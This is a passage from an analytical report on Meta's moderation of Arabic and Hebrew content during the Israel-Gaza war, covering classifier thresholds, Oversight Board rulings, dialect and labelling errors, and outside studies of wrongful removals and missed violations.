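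Meta had a sound reason for not using the Hebrew classifier, because a model trained on too few examples would have hidden many harmless comments. It accepted more missed violations in Hebrew to avoid that risk. Yet despite similar doubts about the Arabic classifier, which had trouble with the local dialect, Meta kept using it in the Palestinian territories and lowered the threshold. Meta may have had evidence that the Arabic classifier was still much better than the Hebrew one, but it has published none.

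Nadim Nashif of 7amleh called the Hebrew classifier "very ineffective" and said the organisation had received hundreds of submissions documenting Hebrew incitement that was still online. *The Intercept* found dozens of results on Instagram for a Hebrew hashtag meaning roughly "erase Gaza". These examples suggest that Meta missed violations, but they don't show how often.

Meta later reported that it had put more resources into moderating Hebrew content after October 7. It did not say how many reviewers it had added, or whether it had begun using the classifier on Instagram comments. In October 2024, ARTICLE 19 and 11 other organisations were still complaining that Meta was not adequately moderating hostile speech in Hebrew.

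### Two rulings in December 2023

The Oversight Board confirmed Meta's use of lower thresholds in two rulings, *Al-Shifa Hospital* and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, which it issued together after 12 days of deliberation. The second concerned a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. The user's caption urged people to watch the video to understand the horror of October 7.

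Meta told the Board that it had lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content under its policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board gave no percentages and did not mention a stricter setting for Palestinians. The *Journal*'s account also differs from the Board's in describing hidden comments rather than removed content, and in referring to the Palestinian territories, which include the West Bank, rather than only Gaza. Meta may have made two separate changes, or the Board may have received a less detailed description of the same change.

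Neither video is a clear example of a mistake caused by a lower threshold. Meta's software removed the hostage video because it matched a copy in a Media Matching Service bank, so no threshold was involved. The classifiers' confidence scores for the hospital video were so high that it might have been removed under the old setting too. The Oversight Board said only that the lower threshold "may" have made matters worse. The rulings show that Meta changed the settings, but not how many mistakes resulted.

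In the hostage case, over-enforcement came instead from a rule that changed more slowly than events. Meta banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if the user condemned the attack. The company wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and stop people from using such videos to celebrate Hamas. But hostages' families soon began sharing the footage to raise awareness, and Israel's government shared it to answer people who denied the atrocities. Around October 20, Meta started allowing it behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, whose posts are guaranteed extra human review. On November 16, Meta extended the exception to new posts from all accounts, but it did not announce the exception until December 5.

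The Oversight Board accepted the original ban but held that Meta should have relaxed it sooner. The Board had previously criticised the cross-check lists as a source of unequal treatment. For almost four weeks, Meta could remove an ordinary Israeli's post but allow a listed account to publish the same content. An auditor would count these removals as correct, as with removals under the old ban on "shaheed".

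Meta also withheld the strikes that would normally follow an automatic match with a bank, and the user who posted the hostage video received none. The Board described this exemption as applying to matches, and it is less clear whether Meta also withheld strikes when a classifier removed a post at the lower threshold. The Board considered withholding strikes reasonable but not enough, because users still could not share the information.

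### Did Meta restore the thresholds?

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but they were still in force on December 11, 2023. PBS reported that, after the rulings, the company said there would be no further updates on the hostage case because the Board had made no recommendations.

A year later, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. The BBC had asked about the stricter treatment of Palestinians' comments on Instagram, so Meta's answer probably includes the 25% threshold, although the BBC's article does not explicitly mention thresholds. Meta most likely raised the thresholds between December 2023 and December 2024. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Meta has not said whether the figure went back to 80%. Its 2024 and 2025 progress reports on BSR's recommendations do not discuss the subject.

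The Board had separately asked Meta to explain in plain language how it sets thresholds. Meta marked that recommendation as complete in its report on the second half of 2024. It could satisfy the request by describing the process, without publishing the setting for any place or period. Because the date is missing, researchers who find that Instagram hid fewer Palestinian comments in late 2024 than in early 2024 can't tell whether people had become less hostile or Meta had changed a threshold.

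### An accuracy score for Arabic but not for Hebrew

The former employee who gave The Guardian Meta's guidance on boycotts also shared documents from spring 2024 on how the company checks its own decisions. Experts grade a selection of decisions by moderators and software to produce a score called "policy precision", which Meta calculated for languages including English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. According to the documents, scoring was "unfeasible" for a portion of decisions on Hebrew content because of an "absence of translation". The former employee attributed this to a lack of reviewers who knew Hebrew, and said that Meta checked Hebrew decisions only "ad hoc".

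Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. The reply does not directly contradict the documents, because Meta could have had other checks without this particular score. It fits less well with Meta's September 2023 statement that its accuracy programme covered "all markets and policy areas".

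The former employee argued that the difference implied bias and could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. The over-enforcement claim is weak, because regular checks should help Meta find and correct mistaken removals. If anything, Arabic speakers stood to gain from the checks, provided that Meta acted on the results. The documents are better evidence that Meta lacked a like-for-like comparison of the two languages. If a random sample of Arabic decisions scored 85% and a few dozen Hebrew decisions that someone had happened to question scored 90%, Meta could learn very little from those scores about which language had more errors.

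According to the former employee, colleagues had noticed that one of Meta's banks of images and videos, created after October 7, contained images added by mistake, and there was "no process" for removing them. Meta answered that it was "relatively easy" to remove an item added in error. The same documents describe a slightly different problem, which is that Meta had no process for removing items that broke the rules when they were added but were later permitted after a change of policy.

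Meta's denial does not cover that second situation, which the hostage video illustrates. Staff added the footage to a bank when the rule banned it outright, and the rule then changed. Unless someone updated the bank, the software would have kept deleting copies that families were now allowed to post. The former employee said the faulty banks led to over-enforcement of content from both sides.

The former employee said many colleagues feared retaliation or being seen as antisemitic if they complained about the removal of pro-Palestinian posts in Arabic. More than 200 Meta workers signed a letter expressing similar concerns. Meta said employees had many established channels for raising them.

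### The retreat from proactive detection

In January 2025 Meta relaxed some of its rules on hateful content. It also kept proactive detection mainly for severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and began to rely on user reports for the rest. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules" and limiting legitimate political debate, according to the *WIRED* article *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) lists violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment as the areas where Meta searched less. Kaplan said the looser hate speech rules applied everywhere immediately, but the enforcement changes would reach countries outside the United States later.

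Facebook took action on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. These figures come from a July 2026 hearing of Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Asked for a plausible explanation, Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, said, "I truly don’t know, and I don’t want to speculate." The drop has at least two causes, because Meta was looking for less hate speech and its rules classed less speech as hateful. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

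Good defended the new approach as less prone to over-enforcement. He said Jewish users had told him after October 7 that Meta was removing their posts speaking out against antisemitism. He accepted that some violations might now stay up because nobody reported them, and said Meta was monitoring this closely.

The most detailed outside measurement comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers collected nearly eight million comments from the six months before Meta's changes and the six months after, all on Facebook posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most followers. They used OpenAI's language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 to identify comments that probably broke Meta's current rules, and applied those rules to both periods. Manual checks found the results about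 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Meta began recommending more political content. The last two columns of this table adjust for that growth.

| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
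| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Threats quadrupled in number, but as a share of all comments they rose by about two thirds. Hateful conduct increased by a similar proportion, and bullying did not become more common. The lawmakers received far more abuse, but much of the increase came from the larger number of comments.

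The CCDH connects the rise to a fall in enforcement. Meta's reports show that it automatically removed 35 million items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, which did not make up the difference. The timing fits the CCDH's explanation, but the study has no comparison group, and American politics also changed when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

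Meta told *WIRED* that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", and that it could not address the findings without seeing the full research. *WIRED* had sent Meta the abusive comments cited in the report. Meta did not comment on them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. Meta's reply and the CCDH's findings can both be true, because prevalence is an estimate for the whole platform, and replies to well-known politicians are a tiny and unusually hostile part of it.

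The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, found a similar pattern on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress, where antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9, according to JNS's opinion article *The data makes it undeniable*. These counts, too, would rise with the total number of comments. The article also accuses Facebook of removing the accounts of people who document antisemitism. In April 2026 the ADL reported that Instagram had left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL researchers flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post. If Meta's rules forbade most of that content, the result is a serious problem for a system that depends on user reports.

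### What the retreat may mean for Arabic and Hebrew

None of these studies measured Arabic or Hebrew, and Meta has not published the effects of the change for each language. The claims below are inferred from the rules and from BSR's finding that the policy on dangerous organisations affects Palestinians more.

Meta still searches proactively for praise of listed groups such as Hamas, but now searches less for hate speech. Suppose its software had been removing 100 Arabic posts, 60 for praising terrorism and 40 for hate speech, and 30 Hebrew posts, 3 for praising terrorism and 27 for hate speech. If Meta stopped searching for hate speech, its software would remove 60 Arabic posts and 3 Hebrew ones. Speakers of both languages would lose fewer posts, including fewer that Meta's rules permit. But the ratio of Arabic to Hebrew removals would rise from about 3 to 20, even though no classifier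 had become less accurate. The remaining Arabic removals would also be those that carry Meta's heavier penalties.

Another reason posts from Gaza may benefit less is that Meta still proactively detects graphic content. The company attributed a fall in such content on Facebook in late 2025 to adjustments in its detection technology. Software of this kind removed the video from Al-Shifa Hospital.

Moderation of hate speech and incitement now depends largely on who sees a post and reports it. Arab citizens of Israel often read Hebrew and can report threats against them, while many people in Gaza cannot read the threats. A call for violence in a Hebrew group whose members all approve of it may never be reported. The same is true of an antisemitic post in an Arabic group, unless it also praises an organisation on Meta's list.

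## Why might a classifier make more mistakes in one language than in another?

BSR suspected that Meta's Arabic classifiers were less accurate for Palestinian speech, but it did not test why. Outsiders cannot examine those classifiers, so most of the evidence on causes comes from classifiers that academics have built from public posts. The academics usually take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a few thousand labelled examples. The resulting classifiers' scores don't measure how well Meta's systems work, but experiments with them can show whether a given problem leads to wrongful removals or missed violations.

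### Dialect

A classifier trained on standard Arabic, or on the dialects of other regions, will process Palestinian posts containing words that were rare in its training data. It may take a harmless idiom literally, such as *tuqburni* ("may you bury me"), which Levantine speakers say to people they love. It may also fail to recognise an insult. CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist*, which summarises an article by Mahmoud Elmasry, attributes both kinds of error to training on standard Arabic.

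The experimental evidence is better for missed violations. *Content-Localization based System for Analyzing Sentiment and Hate Behaviors* (2023) compares a hate speech classifier for Levantine Arabic with one for Gulf Arabic, both trained on material that software had adapted from English. On real Levantine tweets, the Levantine classifier caught 67% of the hateful ones, with a precision of 76%, while the Gulf classifier caught 38%, with a precision of 81%. The classifier trained on the wrong dialect therefore missed more hate speech but wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets, about 9 for every 100 hateful tweets in the sample, compared with about 21 for the Levantine classifier. A similar experiment with Spanish material, in *Content-Localization based Neural Machine Translation for Informal Dialectal Arabic* (2023), found a smaller gap, with the Gulf classifier catching 54% of Levantine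 hate speech and the Levantine one 67%.

A classifier that is weak in a dialect may give a comment a middling score whether or not it breaks the rules. That score may be too low for Instagram to hide the comment at its normal threshold, so Instagram could miss violations in quiet times. In a crisis, Instagram could wrongly hide harmless comments with the same score, because it would be high enough at the 25% threshold that Meta set for the Palestinian territories.

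One classifier may be enough for several Arabic dialects, although BSR asked Meta to assess having a separate one for each. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. A single classifier trained on all three dialects did about as well as three separate ones. A shared classifier does need training data from every dialect, labeled by people who speak it.

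Meta instead added software that identifies a post's dialect. Zaghouani (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, tested whether information about dialect helps, using 24,051 prompts to AI systems in six varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian. It helped when built into the model's internal representation of the text, but not when supplied as a cue in the prompt. Performance differed substantially between well-resourced varieties and those of North Africa, so Palestinian Arabic is not necessarily the dialect that software handles worst.

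### Labels from reviewers who misread a dialect

A classifier can have plenty of Palestinian training examples and still make mistakes because the examples are mislabeled. Suppose an idiom appears in 50 permitted posts, and reviewers from another country mark 40 of them as violations. The classifier will learn to give such posts a score near 0.8. If the platform then removes 50 more posts with the idiom and asks the same reviewers to check, they will probably approve about 40 of the removals. The measured precision would then be about 80%, although Palestinian reviewers would have approved none of the removals.

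Whether reviewers wrongly remove a post or wrongly leave it up depends on what they do when they are unsure. Meta tells them to remove ambiguous posts about the groups in its strictest tier, so they will tend to remove posts about those groups that they misunderstand. Under the rule on hateful conduct, a reviewer who doesn't recognise a local slur will probably leave the post up.

Academic datasets show that the choice of annotators matters. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) examines 15 public datasets, some on offensive and hate speech, and finds that how far a sentence is from standard Arabic helps predict whether its annotators agree. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited people who lived in the right country, regardless of origin, and some of the resulting labels "diverged markedly" from the rest.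 They then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook was using mostly Moroccan reviewers for posts from across the Arab world.

### Religious and political vocabulary

Armed groups such as Hamas use the same religious phrases as millions of other Arabic speakers. If a phrase appears in a classifier's training data mostly in posts praising such groups, the classifier may treat the phrase itself as a sign of a violation.

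The way developers choose training posts can exaggerate the link between a phrase and rule-breaking. In an invented example, a phrase appears in 60% of posts that break the rule on dangerous organisations and in 10% of permitted posts. If the training set contains equal numbers of each, 86% of the training posts with the phrase will be violations. But if only 1% of posts on the platform break the rule, then in every 10,000 posts the phrase will appear in 60 violations and 990 permitted posts, so only 6% of posts with the phrase will be violations. Unless the developers correct for this difference, a classifier that relies on the phrase will give these posts a score of 0.86 instead of 0.06.

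Balanced training sets are common because violations are rare. For *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues had 1,200 offensive Hebrew tweets and 14,681 harmless ones, but kept only 1,300 of the harmless ones for training and testing.

Misleading words cause errors in Hebrew too. In *Offensive language detection in Hebrew*, Vanetik, Litvak and colleagues (2022) built classifiers for Arabic and Hebrew, and two researchers fluent in both languages examined a sample of the mistakes. A classifier had flagged one harmless Arabic comment because it contained the word "traitors". Single words explained seven of the 26 Hebrew mistakes, and five of those seven probably occurred because the team had used the same words to search for offensive comments. Still, misleading words should cause more wrongful removals in Arabic under Meta's rule on dangerous organisations,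 because Meta's list contains many more groups that write in Arabic than in Hebrew.

A classifier trained on good labels can classify religious language correctly. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, a general-purpose language model wrongly flagged as sexist 35 comments that gave religious or modesty advice, such as a reminder that Muslim women must wear the hijab. Neither of the two classifiers trained on native speakers' labels flagged any of the 35.

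### Scarce Hebrew training data

Hebrew has few speakers, and researchers have labelled few Hebrew posts. *Towards Safer Hebrew Communication* (Vanetik, Liberov and colleagues, 2025) lists the available collections for offensive language. The largest are Hamad and colleagues' collection of 15,881 tweets and a set of 5,217 Facebook comments. Another project gathered about eight million tweets but labelled only 450.

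A company that leaves a weak Hebrew classifier switched off, as Meta did for Instagram comments, will miss violations. If it uses the classifier anyway, or uses one trained on another language, it may remove too much. When Vanetik and colleagues trained a model on Arabic tweets and tested it on Hebrew comments, it caught 90% of the offensive comments, but only 45% of the comments it flagged were offensive. Flagging every comment would have been nearly as precise, since 40% of the test comments were offensive. A model trained on Hebrew and tested on Arabic caught only 26% of offensive tweets.

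Their ordinary Hebrew classifier scored much better, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 78%, but these scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless comments. If 100 of every 10,000 comments on a platform were offensive, it would catch 78 of them and flag about 1,250 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to 6%.

### Word formation and spelling

Arabic and Hebrew both attach short words such as "and", "the" and "to" to the word that follows. In the Hebrew chant *mavet la'aravim*, "death to Arabs", "to Arabs" is a single written word, so a filter that looks only for the separate word for "Arabs" will miss it. Vanetik and colleagues compared simple models that counted whole words with models that counted short sequences of letters, which can find a familiar word inside a longer one. The models that counted letter sequences had higher recall in every comparison. For one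 type of model, recall rose from 27% to 38% in Hebrew and from 28% to 43% in Arabic.

Written Arabic and Hebrew usually leave out short vowels, so different words can look the same. The Arabic letters *q-t-l* can mean "he killed" or "he was killed". The Hebrew word for "Arabs" is spelled the same as the word for "guarantors" in a well-known saying that all Jews are responsible for one another. A classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell such words apart, and when it fails, it can flag a harmless post or miss a harmful one.

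It is less clear how well language models distinguish between the possible readings of ambiguous Hebrew words in abusive posts. *Do Pretrained Contextual Language Models Distinguish between Hebrew Homograph Analyses?* (2024) introduces a large dataset of such words, but its compilers removed offensive sentences because these made the annotators uncomfortable. They warn that their scores may not hold for offensive language.

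Arabic and Hebrew writing both attach some words to others and leave out many vowels, so neither feature can easily explain why a platform would remove too much content in one language and too little in the other.

### Translation

In October 2023, Instagram's "see translation" feature added the word "terrorist" to some users' profiles that combined the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God", according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. It translated one harmless profile as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Meta apologised and fixed the problem but did not explain it.

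The feature translated the Arabic phrase correctly when users entered it alone, and made the error only when they added "Palestinian". Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of CDT suggested that the translation model had learned to associate "Palestinian" with "terrorist" from its training text, since many posts on the internet call Palestinians terrorists. The users' tests fit this explanation, but nobody outside Meta could confirm it.

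The feature translated profiles for readers, and nothing suggests that it caused removals. A similar error could lead to removals if a platform translated posts into English before scoring them, or if a reviewer relied on the translation.

Translation can also conceal abuse. One Hebrew tweet collected by Hamad and colleagues curses an Israeli journalist with a traditional formula meaning "may her name and memory be erased". The English version printed beside it has "be remembered" instead of "be erased". A reviewer who saw only the English would think it was a blessing. The team's list of search terms contains another apparent mistranslation. It pairs the English "Hamas" with the Hebrew word for "enthusiasm", which is what *hamas* means in Arabic. Translation errors can therefore cause wrongful removals or missed violations in both languages.

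### Why scores from different datasets cannot be compared

Comparing the best score for Arabic with the best score for Hebrew can mislead. The table shows four datasets: Facebook comments and Arabic tweets from Vanetik and colleagues, Hebrew tweets from Hamad and colleagues, and YouTube comments from Bazaid and Zubiaga. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for offensive and harmless posts.

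| Dataset | Size | Share offensive | Kappa | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew Facebook comments | 5,217 | 40% | 0.82 | F1 0.79 |
| Hebrew tweets | 15,881 | 8% | None: one annotator per tweet | Accuracy 68% |
| Arabic tweets | 9,000 | 28% | 0.75 | F1 0.89 |
| Arabic YouTube comments | 6,731 | 42% (sexist) | 0.53 | Macro-F1 0.77 |

On these figures, either the Arabic or the Hebrew classifier could be the better one, depending on which rows are compared. The studies differ in where the posts came from, how they were selected, what the annotators were looking for and which score the researchers reported. Vanetik and colleagues found their Arabic tweets by searching for keywords typical of offensive speech, which makes classification easier if the same keywords indicate which tweets are offensive. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) describes a dataset meant not to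 favour any topic or dialect.

The share of offensive posts varies even more widely in other Arabic collections. *Transfer Learning Approach for Arabic Offensive Language Detection System* (2021) uses four, in which the offensive share ranges from 19% of a set of tweets to 80% of a set of comments deleted from Al Jazeera's website. Agreement between annotators also depends on the question they are asked. Zaghouani and Biswas report in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) that annotators of 10,000 Arabic tweets reached an agreement of 0.86 on whether a tweet was offensive but only 0.71 on whom it targeted.

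Scores change greatly between datasets even within one language. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites an experiment in which classifiers lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 when researchers tested them on a different dataset. The 10-point gap between the Hebrew and Arabic F1 scores in the table falls within that range.

Hamad and colleagues found a similar drop in Hebrew. A model trained on an earlier set of Facebook comments was 86% accurate on comments from that set. In a balanced test on the team's own tweets, about half of which were offensive, a model trained on the Facebook comments was 57% accurate, little better than chance. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that the two groups of annotators had different guidelines, and that what offends one community may not offend another.

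The annotators were three Palestinian graduate students living in Haifa. They labelled as hate a tweet telling Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of the Knesset, that he was still an Arab nationalist who wanted Israel destroyed as a Jewish state. Other annotators might have labelled it a harsh accusation about a politician's views. If a classifier left the tweet up, that would count as a missed violation under the students' label but as a correct decision under the other.

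### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree even when they share a dialect and instructions. In the study by Bazaid and Zubiaga, three native speakers labelled each comment, and they disagreed on about a third. One of the Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%, although all of them did well on clear test cases. The main systems in the study were wrong on 30–45% of the disputed comments, compared with 9–23% of the others. Some of these answers were counted as wrong simply because they matched the label of the outvoted annotator.

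*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on posts about the war. The organisers gathered 15,000 Facebook posts containing the word "Gaza" from verified accounts, 3,000 each in Arabic, Hebrew, English, French and Hindi. Sixteen teams labelled posts using seven options, including biased against Palestine, biased against Israel and unbiased. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.45 within teams and 0.22 between them. Each team wrote its own guidelines, so part of the gap comes from different instructions.

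Annotators marked 52% of Hebrew posts and 27% of Arabic posts as biased against Palestine. They marked 3% of Hebrew posts and 14% of Arabic posts as biased against Israel. These differences are little evidence of how language affects annotators, because the posts in each language were different. The organisers had selected the most popular posts in each language, and popular Hebrew posts during a war may well favour Israel.

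The annotators could also see which language a post came from, which the organisers acknowledged might have influenced them. None reported Hebrew as a native language, and those who couldn't read it used machine translations. Most teams judged one Hebrew post to be biased against Palestine, although its hostility was aimed at "the Hamas Nazis", whom the writer wanted to see destroyed. Many Israelis would say it attacked only Hamas.

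People's backgrounds don't determine their labels in any simple way. One of the teams was ten law students at Birzeit University in the West Bank, all native Arabic speakers. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students marked 28% of Hebrew posts as biased against Palestine, about half the overall figure, and were more likely to apply that label to French posts. The comparison with the overall figure is rough, because that figure gives extra weight to the posts that every team labelled. Despite three workshops to improve consistency, agreement between pairs of students ranged from perfect to worse than chance.

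### Which causes fit the pattern?

BSR found wrongful removals in Arabic, missed violations in Hebrew and some missed violations in Arabic. The table shows what each cause would predict.

| Cause | Effect in Arabic | Effect in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dialect | Missed violations; wrongful removals if the threshold is low | Little |
| Labels from reviewers who misread a dialect | Wrongful removals under strict rules; missed slurs | Little |
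| Vocabulary shared with listed groups | Wrongful removals of posts with the words; missed threats without them | Smaller, because Meta lists fewer such groups |
| Scarce Hebrew training data | None | Missed violations if the company doesn't use a classifier; wrongful removals if it uses a poor one |
| Attached words and missing vowels | Both kinds of error | Both kinds of error |
| Mistranslation | Both kinds of error | Both kinds of error |

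Two causes together could explain the whole pattern, though no single cause does. The lack of a Hebrew classifier explains the missed violations in Hebrew. A classifier that relied too heavily on certain words could explain both the wrongful removals and the missed violations in Arabic, because it would remove a prayer for a dead relative and overlook a threat made in ordinary language. The models that counted whole words in the experiments by Vanetik and colleagues had a similar weakness. In Arabic, their precision was 96–99%, but the weakest of them caught only 28% of offensive tweets.

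Vocabulary, dialect, and bad labels could each explain the Arabic errors, but they predict different patterns within Arabic. If vocabulary causes the errors, Moroccans and Palestinians who use the same religious phrase should have posts removed about equally often. If the classifier handles the Palestinian dialect poorly, it should also make more mistakes on Palestinian posts with no religious or political words than on similar posts in dialects it handles better. If the labels are wrong, retraining the model on posts relabeled by Palestinians should reduce the errors.

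Meta has not published a comparison of this kind. The closest evidence is its conclusion that routing the most severe Arabic posts by dialect would make moderation more precise. That supports the explanation about labels but doesn't show how many of the classifier's errors came from the labels.

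## What do outside studies show about removals and missed violations?

Outside researchers cannot see the records Meta keeps that they would need to calculate error rates in Arabic and Hebrew. They have to collect deleted posts from the people who wrote them, search for violations that are still online, or post test material themselves. Their studies leave little doubt that Meta both removes posts it should allow and misses violations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it makes these mistakes or in which language it makes them more often.

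### Arab readers' verdicts on 448 deleted posts

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) tested whether Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted broke its rules. In May 2021, days after the ceasefire, they published a form on the Facebook page of one of the researchers, who had about 10,000 followers. The form asked for posts whose deletion had led to a penalty on the user's account. Users shared it more than 1,300 times and sent 588 responses in two weeks. The researchers kept the 448 that included the full text and details. Egyptians submitted 44% of them and people in Palestine only 4%.

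The researchers then paid 106 annotators from Arab countries to judge the posts, with ten annotators per post. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had deleted them. They checked each post against short Arabic definitions of Facebook's rules and then gave their own opinion on whether it should be deleted. The researchers included 50 test items with obvious answers among the real posts and discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

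| | Does it break the rules? | Should it come down, in your opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements answering "no" | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Posts with at least seven "no" answers out of ten | 236 (53%) | 278 (62%) |
| Posts with at least seven "yes" answers | 147 (33%) | 72 (16%) |
| Posts in between | 65 (15%) | 98 (22%) |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The first row gives shares of 4,480 individual judgements, although Magdy and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of annotators. A clear majority of the annotators who judged each post thought Facebook had been wrong for about half of the posts and right for about a third.

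The annotators' answers depended heavily on the subject of the post. They mostly agreed with Facebook about attacks on Jews, Israelis, religious minorities and gay people. Eight out of ten would have removed "God damn the Jews", so they weren't simply excusing hostility towards the other side. But they mostly disagreed with Facebook about posts supporting Palestinians or the "resistance", including Hamas and its leaders. These posts made up 41% of the collection. None of the ten would have removed a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas.

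Facebook banned praise of designated people at the time, and it may well have counted the prayer as praise. The annotators' instructions mentioned praise for people "engaged in terrorist activity" but did not name any, so each annotator had to decide whether Yassin fit that description. Many of the disagreements may therefore be about who is a terrorist, and Facebook may have applied its own rule correctly. If the 236 posts that annotators cleared include all 184 or so posts about the resistance, and Facebook was right to remove all of those, it still removed about 52 others by mistake, or 12% of the collection, provided the annotators were right about them. If the annotators were right about all 236, the share removed by mistake rises to 53%.

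Neither figure applies to Arabic removals in general, because people chose what to submit. They submitted posts during a campaign to give Facebook's app one-star ratings, and 93% of them called the company "highly biased". The collection also contains unusually few successful appeals. About 300 of the submitted posts had gone to appeal and only 16 of those appeals had succeeded, roughly one in 20, whereas Facebook's leaked documents recorded errors in nearly half of appealed Arabic removals. Users who had already won their appeals had less reason to fill in the form.

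The three researchers disclose that two of them sympathise with the Palestinians and one is neutral. They also note that they had no posts from the Israeli side, and suggest repeating the study in Hebrew.

### 1,049 to one

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the best-known collection of complaints from the current war. In October 2023 the organisation published a call in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint about Israel and Palestine. By November 28 it had received 1,285 reports. Researchers looked at screenshots, notices from Meta and the surrounding conversation, and excluded cases with too little evidence and posts that might incite violence, discrimination or hostility. That left 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one support for Israel.

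It is tempting to read this as a measure of how Meta treats the two sides. Human Rights Watch itself warns that the cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. The number of valid complaints that any monitoring group receives is *N* × *f* × *r*, where *N* is the number of permitted posts, *f* is the false positive rate and *r* is the share of wrongly moderated posts that someone reports to the group. Only *f* measures the platform's accuracy. In this invented example, it is the same for both groups:

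| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| False positive rate (*f*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrongly moderated posts | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share reported to the monitoring group (*r*) | 20% | 0.2% |
| Complaints received | 1,000 | 1 |

The platform could even be ten times less accurate for Group B. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly moderate 5,000 of Group B's posts, but the monitoring group would still receive just one complaint if it heard about only one in 5,000 of those errors.

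There are good reasons to think that *r* differed in 2023. Human Rights Watch's call reached people in Israel, but the organisation accuses Israel of apartheid, and many of Israel's supporters would not ask it for help. One of its screening criteria was whether a post peacefully supported Palestine or Palestinians, which seems inconsistent with a call open to all viewpoints. The ratio is compatible with equal treatment, bias against Palestinians, or bias in the other direction.

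The cases are better evidence of how things went wrong. In more than 300 of them, users provided evidence that they could not appeal, which is more than enough to show that the appeals system was failing some people. *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied*, The Markup's investigation of Instagram, reports that Human Rights Watch also found hundreds of cases in which Meta acted under its rule on dangerous organisations because of a neutral mention of Hamas.

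Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries. They therefore reveal little about Meta's Arabic classifiers, but they suggest that some mistakes depended on a post's subject rather than its language. The Markup describes one such mistake. In October 2023 Nabeel Shah, who normally posted about family life and a bone-broth business, shared casualty figures with the comment "There is no Hamas in the West Bank". Instagram deleted the post for supporting a dangerous organisation and gave Shah a strike that would last a year. When The Markup asked about it four months later, Meta said it had made a mistake.

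Some of the other removals may have been correct under Meta's rules, because Human Rights Watch looked for interference with speech that international human rights standards protect. Those standards cover peaceful support for a political movement even if the United States lists it as a terrorist organisation.

### The 3,520 cases

*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analyses the largest collection, 3,520 cases on Facebook and Instagram from January 2021 to December 2025. Fabio Cristiano works at Utrecht University, but 7amleh published the report and collected the cases through 7or, a website where users can report that a platform has removed a post, restricted an account or made it harder to find.

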